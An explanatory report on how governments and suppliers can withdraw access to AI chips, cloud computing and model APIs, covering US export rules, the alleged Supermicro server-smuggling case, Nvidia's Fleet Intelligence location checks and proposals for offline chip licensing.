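# Withdrawing access to AI chips, cloud computing and model APIs after the sale

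## What it means to withdraw access after a transaction

Withdrawing access to AI computing power means ending a customer's use of it after a supplier has sold it or agreed to provide it. Governments try to do this through export controls and sanctions, and companies through their terms of service. This became pressing after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Those restrictions applied to shipments and did not settle what to do about a chip that had already reached the wrong buyer, or about a Chinese company that rented the same kind of chip in a data centre abroad.

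### Buying, renting and calling a model

Suppose a small company wants to build a program for reading medical scans. It needs accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. It can get access to them in three ways.

When a company buys AI chips, it takes both possession and ownership of them, and it runs them in its own building on its own electricity. The seller may still owe repairs or software updates and can withhold them, but a chip ordinarily keeps working without updates.

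A company can rent AI chips through cloud computing, which lets it use computing power over a network on machines that the provider or its partner runs. The basic form is called infrastructure as a service. The company receives a login and hours of machine time, and the machines stay where they are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which examines what such providers could do for regulators, attributes the popularity of renting to the large upfront cost of a data centre and to economies of scale.

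A company can also use a finished model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on machines the customer does not control. The company sends a scan, and the supplier runs the model and returns an answer. The supplier keeps the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider because the customer gets a preconfigured model, not hardware to use as it likes.

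A seller has done its part once the goods arrive, but the provider under a rental or API contract has to keep supplying the service every hour or with every request, so it can withdraw access by stopping. The contract and the law determine whether it is allowed to stop, and a provider that cuts off a paying customer without good grounds may have to pay damages.

Most real arrangements combine several of these deals. A chip maker sells accelerators to a data-centre operator, the operator rents them to a model developer, and the developer sells API access to thousands of customers. OpenAI has worked this way with Microsoft, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with Amazon and Google. On delivery, the chip maker loses control of the chips and the operator gains control over its tenants' access to them. A government that has no direct control over a chip can therefore still put pressure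 on whoever rents it out, and an operator that closes a single account may take down every product that depends on it.

### Denial and revocation

Denial means refusing access before a transaction, and the standard example is a refused export licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decides on applications under *Part 750* of its regulations, which covers licensing. It has to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, though several kinds of delay do not count towards the limit. If BIS intends to refuse, it writes to the applicant with its reasons within five days of the decision. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and the refusal becomes final on the 45th day unless BIS reverses the decision. This process is slow, but the delay does the government little harm because the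 chips are still in the seller's warehouse.

BIS can also make license denial more or less likely for a whole class of goods. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. Such a change affects future shipments but not chips already in China.

Revocation means ending access that a customer already has, and it can take a legal or technical form. Technical revocation makes the use impossible. For example, when a cloud provider closes an account, the customer can no longer log in and their jobs stop, whether or not they agree with the decision.

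Revoking a licence withdraws legal permission but may not stop the use. Export licences generally last four years, and BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any of them "in whole or in part, without notice". It can stop a shipment at any stage, and can order goods in transit to be returned or unloaded at any port of call. The section on revocation gives BIS no similar power over goods that have arrived. If BIS revokes a licence after half the machines have reached a foreign data centre, the other half stays in the exporting country and the installed half keeps running. For the installed machines, revocation changes at most what their owner may lawfully do with them and the penalty the owner risks.

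Permission can also end without anyone withdrawing a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US rule of November 2026 under which chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their operator starts renting them to certain customers. This requirement takes effect without any change to the chips themselves.

Technical revocation can also happen when no law requires it. Heim and colleagues point out that providers can enforce their own terms of service, and a customer who breaches those terms can lose an account without having broken any law.

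### Five questions

Five questions bring out how one withdrawal differs from another.

Whoever orders a cut-off often needs someone else to carry it out. A government can issue an order, but only the company that runs the service can close the account, as in June 2026, when a US order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline. If an accelerator is in the buyer's own building, the buyer the government wants to stop may be the only one able to switch it off.

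Closing an account takes little time. Most of the delay comes from making the decision and from any grace period that follows. The November 2026 rule gave companies already providing remote access above its threshold 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Withdrawing access may affect one user, one company, one model or a whole country. Heim and colleagues rated closing accounts "highly feasible" for cloud providers and noted that it was already widely used. They rated blocking a particular model as not yet possible unless the provider looked at the customer's code or data. A provider worried about one model among twenty on the same account would thus have had to either inspect the customer's work or shut off all twenty. Providers can also take milder measures, such as reducing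 the customer's share of the machines or slowing a suspicious job while they investigate. But these still act on an amount of computing or on a job, and the provider has to know which job is causing the concern.

The residue is what the user keeps after the supplier withdraws access, and it depends on the kind of deal. A buyer of accelerators keeps everything. A renter loses the machines but keeps whatever it has downloaded, including the weights of any model it trained. Anyone with a copy of those weights and suitable hardware can run the model. An API customer never had the weights and keeps only the outputs it saved, which can still be valuable, for instance as training material for another model.

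A customer who has lost one account may regain access by opening another under a different name, going through an intermediary, or moving to a competing supplier. Heim and colleagues raise a related worry, that a developer could split its training among several providers so that none of them sees the whole, and for this reason they want providers to report in a common format. Regaining access is hardly an issue for someone who owns the chips, because they still have them.

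### Noticing a reason to act

Being able to withdraw access quickly helps little if the provider learns too late that it should. For example, a provider might rent 1,000 accelerators for 60 days to an unfamiliar company whose account it can close within a minute. Unknown to the provider, the company belongs to a firm that the provider may not lawfully serve. If the provider finds out after three days, the customer has had 5 percent of the computing it wanted. After 45 days it has had three quarters, and it may have copied out a partly trained model. After 61 days the rental is over, and closing the account stops only the next project.

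Providers can see some of what their customers do, according to Heim and colleagues. They know how much computing each customer uses because they meter it for billing, and they can probably tell a large training run from the everyday running of a finished model. They cannot see what data went into the training without access to the customer's files. Billing records also don't show who owns the company that pays, so providers need an identity check to find out. The researchers thought such checks would likely work if they were rigorous enough and limited to customers with very large orders.

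The reason to withdraw access can come from outside the provider. Heim and colleagues separate verification from enforcement partly because a tip from a law-enforcement agency can justify a cut-off even when billing records show no grounds for one.

In 2023, US law gave cloud providers little incentive to check on their customers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University pointed out that year that providers had no duty to collect information on where their customers were or which chips those customers used. If BIS had banned Americans from renting advanced chips to users in China, a provider would have been liable only if BIS later discovered that the provider had known it was serving users there. CSET expected such a ban to be ineffective until providers were required to collect this information.

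### The legal tools

An export licence is a government's permission to send specified items to specified parties for specified uses. Some exports don't need an individual licence because they fall under standing permissions called licence exceptions. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revoke both licences and licence exceptions. *Protective administrative measures*, a section of the US federal regulations (eCFR), also lets BIS issue a temporary order removing a party's export privileges when a violation is imminent.

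The Entity List is one of several public lists on which BIS names foreign parties of concern. Each list has its own licensing or other requirements, so an exporter has to check which lists, if any, a customer is on.

Country Group D:5 is the export-control list of countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran and North Korea among its members, and Russia is also on it. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the branch that takes delivery is somewhere else. The requirement dates from November 2023.

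An "is informed" letter is a private notice from BIS to a single company. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Avoid Export Diversion to Russia with Enhanced Screening* explains that the letter requires the company to get a licence for particular items, recipients, destinations or activities, and that the company breaks the export rules if it goes ahead without one. This lets BIS restrict one supplier's trade without writing a rule for the whole industry.

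Sanctions prohibit dealings with named people, companies or governments. The Treasury Department administers most US sanctions, and the European Union and the United Kingdom keep their own lists. Sanctions commonly cover services as well as goods, so they can apply to a cloud account even though no item crosses a border.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. A supplier verifies who a customer is, who owns it and, where the rules require it, what the customer will do with the service. These checks can be a condition of a sale as well as of a rental. For example, the Federal Register text of the January 2026 rule on chips for China shows that BIS required the recipient to screen its own users so that barred parties could not use the chips remotely.

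Export controls and sanctions treat services very differently. BIS (2009) found in an advisory opinion on cloud computing that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. BIS (2014) cited that finding in a letter about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it, much like a model API. The reasoning, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes, was that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For years, US export law therefore controlled accelerators, which no one could switch off after delivery, more tightly than rented computing time, which the provider could end at will. The November 2026 rule changes this by placing conditions on the chips inside the data centre and, through them, on what the operator may rent out.

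### The usual claim

Writers on AI and export controls often hold that chips cannot be recalled but services can be stopped at once. Heim and Egan (2023) made roughly this argument to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, and concluded that controls were better applied to rented computing.

The claim concerns revoking access after a sale, which is quite different from denying it beforehand. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts chips among the easiest AI inputs to deny someone because they are physical objects. A supplier can decline to ship them, but after delivery their physical form works in the owner's favor, because the owner has possession of them.

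The claim seems accurate about who holds what on the day after the deal, but what a government can enforce depends on facts that the type of contract does not settle. Chips would become revocable if their makers built in a way to disable them remotely, or if the authorities could find and seize them. A service would be much harder to stop than the claim implies if the customer had its own copy of the weights or signed up again under another name.

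## Smuggled Nvidia servers: what can be done once chips have arrived

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with conspiring to send such servers to China without an export licence. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* calls this the biggest chip-smuggling case since the US controls began in 2022. If the charges are right, many of the servers had been in China for about ten months when the FBI made its arrests.

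### The alleged scheme

The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro who sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian firm, called "Company-1" in the indictment, order servers as if for the firm's own use. Prosecutors say that many of the servers went from US assembly lines to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1, and that a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for buyers in China.

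Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In their announcement, prosecutors gave a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods. The US government was planning to require licences for AI chips bound for Southeast Asia from mid-May 2025. Business Standard quotes a message in which Liaw allegedly told a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The Trump administration later scrapped the licensing plan.

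Bloomberg's sources identified Company-1 as the Bangkok firm OBON and Alibaba as one of the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba said it had no business ties with OBON or Supermicro and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. For an audit in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers, non-working copies of the real machines. According to the indictment, as reported in *Co-founder of tech company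 charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), one auditor never looked at the servers. He was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, while Sun took photos and videos for him.

In December 2025, the Commerce Department did its own inspection. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared for it by using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies, and surveillance cameras recorded them. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement what had started the investigation. Their account suggests that neither a company audit nor a government visit would have detected the dummies if the inspectors had relied on labels.

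### What the case has established so far

Prosecutors charged each of the three with conspiring to violate the export-control statute, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiracies to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to all three counts and to conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

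Supermicro is not a defendant. A board-led investigation found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme, though the company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, points out that the company published few details of the findings. She also notes that an internal review in 2024, when the alleged scheme was already running, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion.

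There is no sign that anyone has recovered a server. Neither the New York announcement of the arrests nor the national version, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, mentions any seized machines. Nothing in the later coverage of Sun's plea or Liaw's trial suggests that a chip has come back from China or stopped running there. The accused have lost their jobs, and Sun will probably go to prison, but whoever holds the servers still has all of them and doesn't need to regain access.

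### Finding chips that are already in China

Two other discoveries in late 2026 came from outside law enforcement. In October, the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which US rules bar from China, in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned telecoms company. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* explains that Lava identified the chips from traces of DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that data-centre operators use to monitor the health of their chips. Outsiders can often reach the program over the internet, sometimes without a password.

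Thirty-two chips would fill only four servers of the common eight-chip design. Lava could not tell where in the network they were, and nobody has shown how they got there. China Telecom may not own them, since telecoms companies also connect and house their customers' equipment. Nvidia did not deny the finding but called smuggling a "nonfactor", and said the diversion in recent court cases amounted to less than half a percent of controlled products. Those cases include only smuggling that was detected, so the true share could be much higher. Someone who finds an exposed copy of the monitoring program can see readings such as temperature and workload, but can't use it to turn the chips off or otherwise control them.

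The second discovery is connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company formerly controlled by the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang. In November 2026, Bloomberg matched serial numbers in Chinese documents and reported that a system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre linked to her. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, then traced the numbers to equipment it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte did not know how the system had reached Shanghai and declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

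In the same month, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies, including its Malaysian subsidiaries, because of the risk that they would divert chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Huang left in August 2025. No court has found that the company smuggled anything. The serial numbers are stronger evidence than most because the manufacturer has confirmed them against its own shipping records, but they don't show who moved the machine. At the end of November, Gigabyte said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

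The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US bill introduced by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner in April 2025, is meant to get such information sooner by paying for it. BIS would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. This would give a warehouse worker or bookkeeper a reason to report servers while they were still in Malaysia or Thailand. A tip about servers already running in Shanghai would mainly help to build a prosecution.

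### Seizure and prosecution

Agents can seize a smuggled chip only before it arrives in China. In one Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped some of them under false descriptions. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, and that about $50 million worth reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying that the authorities had kept roughly another $100 million worth from leaving.

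Seizure can also be quick. In a related case, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse put false brand labels on Nvidia chips on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. In a Florida case, however, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China before agents stopped the later shipments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

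American agents could seize the chips in Atlanta and New Jersey because they were still in the United States. The Supermicro servers were allegedly exported to a plausible buyer and then changed hands in Southeast Asia, where seizing them would have required another government's help. Seizing servers in mainland China would require Beijing's help, because American officials cannot collect a server there even if a US court orders its forfeiture.

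Prosecution acts on people and their money. It can stop an organizer from sending the next shipment and can deter others, though evidently not everyone. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of another company owner in autumn 2026. The chips keep running while a case proceeds. Liaw's trial date is about 22 months after the busiest weeks of the alleged Supermicro shipments, and a Chinese developer could have trained several models in that time.

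### Blacklists and refusals to sell

Once a company is on the Entity List, suppliers generally need a licence to send it more items subject to US export controls, including spare parts. The machines it already has keep working. A listing can still hurt a company that depends on foreign suppliers, banks and customers, because many of them will avoid a listed firm even when the law allows them to deal with it. A smuggling network can respond by setting up a new front company, which may be why the US government listed Megaspeed and its related companies together.

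Manufacturers can also refuse further sales without waiting for a government. Gigabyte said it would stop supplying its Malaysian customer if the customer had broken their agreement, but it believed it had already sent more equipment since shipping the system that ended up in Shanghai. Nvidia went further in November 2026 and told Dell, Supermicro and others to suspend deliveries of its advanced AI servers to several countries, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Such a freeze affects lawful buyers in the region as well as smugglers and, like a refused export licence, does not remove chips from anyone who already has them.

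Refusals of this kind do make additional chips more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Nvidia more than halved the number of buyers it authorizes in Asia, and that a B300 rack sold for $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 internationally. Fewer Chinese companies can afford a rack at nearly five times the international price. But the price gap also leaves smugglers up to $2.2 million per rack to share, and it makes the racks already in China more valuable to their owners.

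### Repair, software and General Prohibition Ten

The tenth general prohibition in the US export rules forbids anyone to deal with an item subject to the rules while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The forbidden dealings include selling, buying, financing, storing, transporting, using and servicing the item. "Knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, so a company can't protect itself by ignoring obvious warning signs. No licence exception applies. A company that reports its own violation can ask BIS for permission to do things the prohibition would otherwise forbid.

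If a Shanghai data centre sends a faulty accelerator to an authorized repair shop in Singapore, and the shop repairs it after finding its serial number on a list of diverted machines, the shop breaks General Prohibition Ten even though it had no part in the smuggling. A bank also breaks the rule if it knowingly accepts a diverted server as security for a loan. Companies linked to Alice Huang used up to $270 million in AI computing equipment to raise financing, according to Chinese central bank records that Reuters examined. Much of that equipment was listed at the Shanghai data centre where Bloomberg located the Blackwell system, but it is unknown how much of the equipment was contraband.

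The prohibition therefore applies to every later owner of the chip, and formally bars them even from running it. BIS used this broad scope in May 2025, when it warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could break the same rule, because the chips had probably been made in violation of US controls. The prohibition revokes access only in law, so it deters companies that do business in the United States. A Chinese operator that has no such business and has already bought a smuggled server has little more to fear from using it.

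Nvidia says smuggled servers tend not to last because they get no official support or software updates (Jacobs, *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*). Lack of support probably does matter for systems like the 72-chip one, where the chips are wired to work as one and a fault in the shared parts can idle many of them. But a server can run on the software already installed, and Nvidia offers many of its drivers for public download. Reuters also reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, one of them up to 500 a month. Buyers who pay $2.8 million for a rack presumably expect it to keep working for some time without official updates.

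### Why the seller cannot take the chips back

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) leaves a manufacturer little room to use its patents to control chips it has already sold. Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Impression Products acquired empties that customers had passed on despite that agreement, refilled them and sold them. Lexmark sued for patent infringement and lost. The court held that a patent owner who sells an item gives up all its patent rights in that item, whatever conditions it attached to the sale and whether the sale took place in the United States or abroad.

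Lexmark's customers had still made a promise, and the court accepted that Lexmark might be able to sue them for breaking it. A patent owner can sue anyone who makes or uses the invention without permission, but a contract normally binds only the parties to it. Gigabyte's customers promised in writing not to divert its servers. If the Malaysian buyer broke that promise, Gigabyte may be able to sue the buyer for damages, but the company running the machine in Shanghai promised Gigabyte nothing. Nvidia is one step further removed, because it sells chips to server makers, which then sell the servers.

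Companies usually license the software that comes with a chip, even when they sell the chip itself. A licence can set continuing conditions and end when the user breaks them. But the user's copy keeps working after that unless the software was built to check for permission and stop running without it. Nvidia's location checks and the proposals for disabling chips remotely would require that kind of engineering. Otherwise, a supplier that wants a right to the machine itself has to rent it out instead of selling it.

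### Wear and obsolescence

Chips eventually stop being useful even if nobody intervenes. Suppose that each year 5 percent of the chips still working in a smuggled stock fail, and nobody repairs or replaces them. Of 10,000 chips, 9,500 would still work after one year, 9,025 after two, and about 7,740 (77 percent) after five. At that rate, half would fail within 13 to 14 years.

The rate at which chips fail permanently is uncertain. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta described a 54-day stretch of training on 16,384 H100 chips. Faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times, and faults in their memory another 72 times. If each fault had destroyed a different chip, about 9 percent of the chips would be lost each year, and at that rate 62 percent would survive for five years. Many such faults go away after a restart or a repair, so 9 percent is probably too high for permanent losses in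 a well-run data centre. But owners of smuggled chips can't return them under warranty, and may lose more of them permanently.

Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same space and electricity. Meta assumed in its 2025 accounts that most of its servers would last 5.5 years, and Amazon shortened its assumption for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. If, for example, new chips double in speed every two and a half years, then in five years a chip bought today will be a quarter as fast as a new one. If 77 of 100 smuggled chips still ran by then, they would do the work of about 19 new ones. Their owner would have fallen behind competitors with access to new chips, but could still run any model the old chips could run before.

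An owner who can't easily buy replacements also has reason to keep old chips longer than Meta or Amazon would. Recent prices fit this. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China at the end of October 2026, around three times as much as a year earlier, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Tom's Hardware reported in its article on the China Telecom chips that servers with the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, had also tripled in price, to as much as $82,000.

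## Nvidia's location checks and the proposals to disable chips remotely

The Blackwell system in Shanghai and the B300 chips in China Telecom's network were discovered more or less by luck, through serial numbers and an exposed monitoring program. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a more systematic way to track chips. Cloud providers outside the United States that belong to its "neocloud" group will have to run a program called Fleet Intelligence, which lets them show BIS auditors what chips they have and where they are. A neocloud is a company that mainly rents out AI chips, unlike general cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft.

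Nvidia says the program already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a small part of what it has sold. In May, Nvidia (2026) said its own cloud service alone had hundreds of thousands of chips.

Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what penalty a provider would face for ignoring it.

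Nvidia can pressure providers through its partner programme. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that Nvidia had already begun requiring companies in the region to enrol in Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get preferred access to new chips, so a provider that dropped out might wait longer for its next delivery.

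### What the software reports

Fleet Intelligence uses a small program called the agent, which runs on the customer's machines and sends data to a central service that Nvidia hosts, according to NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* page. The agent reports each chip's temperature, power use, workload, faults and software versions. Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for finding overheating, idle or failing chips, and operators can use it for free.

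The agent can also check whether a chip is genuine, through a procedure called attestation. The chip measures its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and signs the measurements with its own cryptographic key. Nvidia's servers then compare the measurements with the expected values and return a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand.

Attestation would have exposed the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, because a non-working copy has no key to sign with, even if it carries a new serial-number sticker. But it works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can run the agent but can't prove their identity to Nvidia this way.

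A genuine chip may still be in the wrong country, and the evidence of its location is weaker than the evidence that it is genuine. Operators can group their machines into "compute zones" that represent sites, but they type in the zone names themselves, so a machine in Shanghai could be labelled "Johor". Reuters reported in 2025 that the software also estimates location from the time signals take to travel between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers. That estimate was about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Tom's Hardware also found that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Nvidia's November announcement does not explain how the program establishes location.

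The operator can also switch the agent off. Nvidia's *Usage* manual gives one command for stopping the agent and another for removing a machine from the service. Once a machine is removed, the agent sends Nvidia no data until someone enrols it again. Neither command affects the chip, because the agent can only read information and can't change settings.

If 64 of a Malaysian provider's 5,000 enrolled chips stopped reporting, the provider might have sold them to a smuggler, but it might also have retired the machines or changed a firewall setting. Nvidia would have to ask, and perhaps send someone to look. Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Those inspections will probably matter more once inspectors can use the software to decide where to go.

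In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought the program was unlikely to do much against smuggling while it was optional, because operators could decline to take part. The new requirement removes that choice for foreign neoclouds, but it may not cover a company that claims to want servers for its own use, as Company-1 allegedly did.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

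Signal timing could give stronger evidence of a chip's location than a label the operator types in. A server at a known address sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described this approach in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most

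200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t kilometres

from the server. A round trip of 1 ms puts the chip within 100 km, and one of 5 ms puts it within 500 km. The true distance is usually shorter, since cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way takes time to respond. If the chip spends half a millisecond preparing its reply, this adds 50 km to the radius.

Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur. Shanghai is about 3,750 km away, so no reply from there can arrive in less than 37.5 ms. If a chip replies in 3 ms, it is within 300 km of the server and can't be anywhere in China. If it replies in 45 ms, it could be in Shanghai, but it could also be across the street on a congested connection or behind a device that delays every reply. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster, so the method can prove that a chip is near a server but not where a distant chip is.

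Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be inside every server's radius. An operator can enlarge each radius by delaying replies, but can't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Malaysia. A regulator could therefore require owners to show that each chip replies quickly to an approved server, and to account for any that fail. This would need servers close to the lawful data centres, especially near borders. Hanoi, for example, is less than 150 km from China, so a 1 ms reply to a server there would rule out a chip across the border, but a 2 ms reply would not.

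The reply also has to come from the right chip. Otherwise the operator could have an ordinary computer near the server answer for an accelerator in China. To prevent this, the server includes a new random number in each message, and the chip signs it with its own key. Relaying the number to a distant chip doesn't help the operator, because the signal still has to travel the whole distance. The test fails if someone extracts the key from the chip.

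CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, Voltgrid News reports. A signal travels that distance and back in only 0.32 ms. Checks this accurate can distinguish Malaysia from China, but they may not distinguish a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, from one in Singapore, because the two can be less than 32 km apart. If an export licence names a particular building, someone may still have to visit it to confirm that the chips are there.

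Location checks can't identify who is using a chip, even when the location is exact. For example, a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia that never leaves its approved site. The new US rule on remote access deals with such rentals, and Nvidia says it will apply the rule worldwide.

### From finding a chip to stopping it

Finding a smuggled chip does not stop it from running. When Fleet Intelligence was new, Jacobs noted that Nvidia might see a chip in a forbidden region but would have no technical way to deactivate it. Nvidia likewise said that no feature in its chips allows the company or any "remote actor" to disable them, according to Reuters, as quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Software Service Tracks GPU Location*.

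One way to stop an unlicensed chip would be a start-up lock, which would check for a valid permit when the chip was turned on and prevent it from running without one. But the lock would have no effect on a chip that was already running. Servers can go for months without a restart, and an owner who knew the permit had been cancelled would try to avoid restarting.

Disabling a running chip requires either a command from outside or a timer inside the chip. A command could work within seconds, but an owner who expected it could block it by disconnecting the data centre from the internet. A timer needs no connection to stop the chip, because the chip shuts down unless it receives a new permit in time.

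### Offline licensing

Two American think tanks published detailed work on such permits in January 2024. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues, called the idea offline licensing. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed similar permits as part of a broader system of controls built into chips. RAND was partly interested in allowing more exports, because the US government might be able to approve sales it would otherwise have refused if the chips enforced their own licences.

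In a typical design, the chip maker gives each chip an identity, a protected counter and a way to check a permit issuer's signature. To request a permit, the owner sends the issuer the chip's identity and a number the chip has just generated. If the issuer approves, it signs a permit for that chip alone, valid for a set time or a set amount of computing. The chip checks the signature and runs at full performance until the permit runs out, then slows down or stops until the owner supplies another.

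The system is "offline" because the chip never has to contact the issuer directly. The owner can download the permit elsewhere and carry it into the data centre on a memory stick. The issuer withdraws access by not renewing the permit.

A cut-off of this kind takes effect when the current permit expires. With 90-day permits, a chip diverted on day 10 can run for another 80 days. If diversions happen at random times, a diverted chip can run for another 45 days on average. Shorter permits would cut chips off sooner but make more work for lawful owners. A provider with 10,000 chips and 30-day permits would need about 120,000 renewals a year, and its chips would stop if the issuer's system broke down for long enough.

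The issuer also has to know when to refuse a permit. If the allegedly diverted Supermicro servers had needed 90-day permits, Company-1 could have kept requesting them as if it still had the machines, then passed the permits on to the real users. The permits would have stopped the servers only if the issuer had required proof of location before each renewal. Offline licensing therefore works best combined with signal timing or a physical inspection. If the issuer finds that 64 chips are missing, it can refuse to renew their permits without affecting the other chips on the site.

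Researchers disagree less about whether a chip can check a permit than about whether its owner could defeat the check. CNAS found that chips on sale in 2024 already had many of the necessary security functions, but concluded that these would need considerable strengthening. The owner has the chip in its own building and unlimited time to work on it, and a wealthy company or a government could assign specialists to the task. Tampering with one chip may not be worth the expense, but a method that worked cheaply on thousands would make the check useless.

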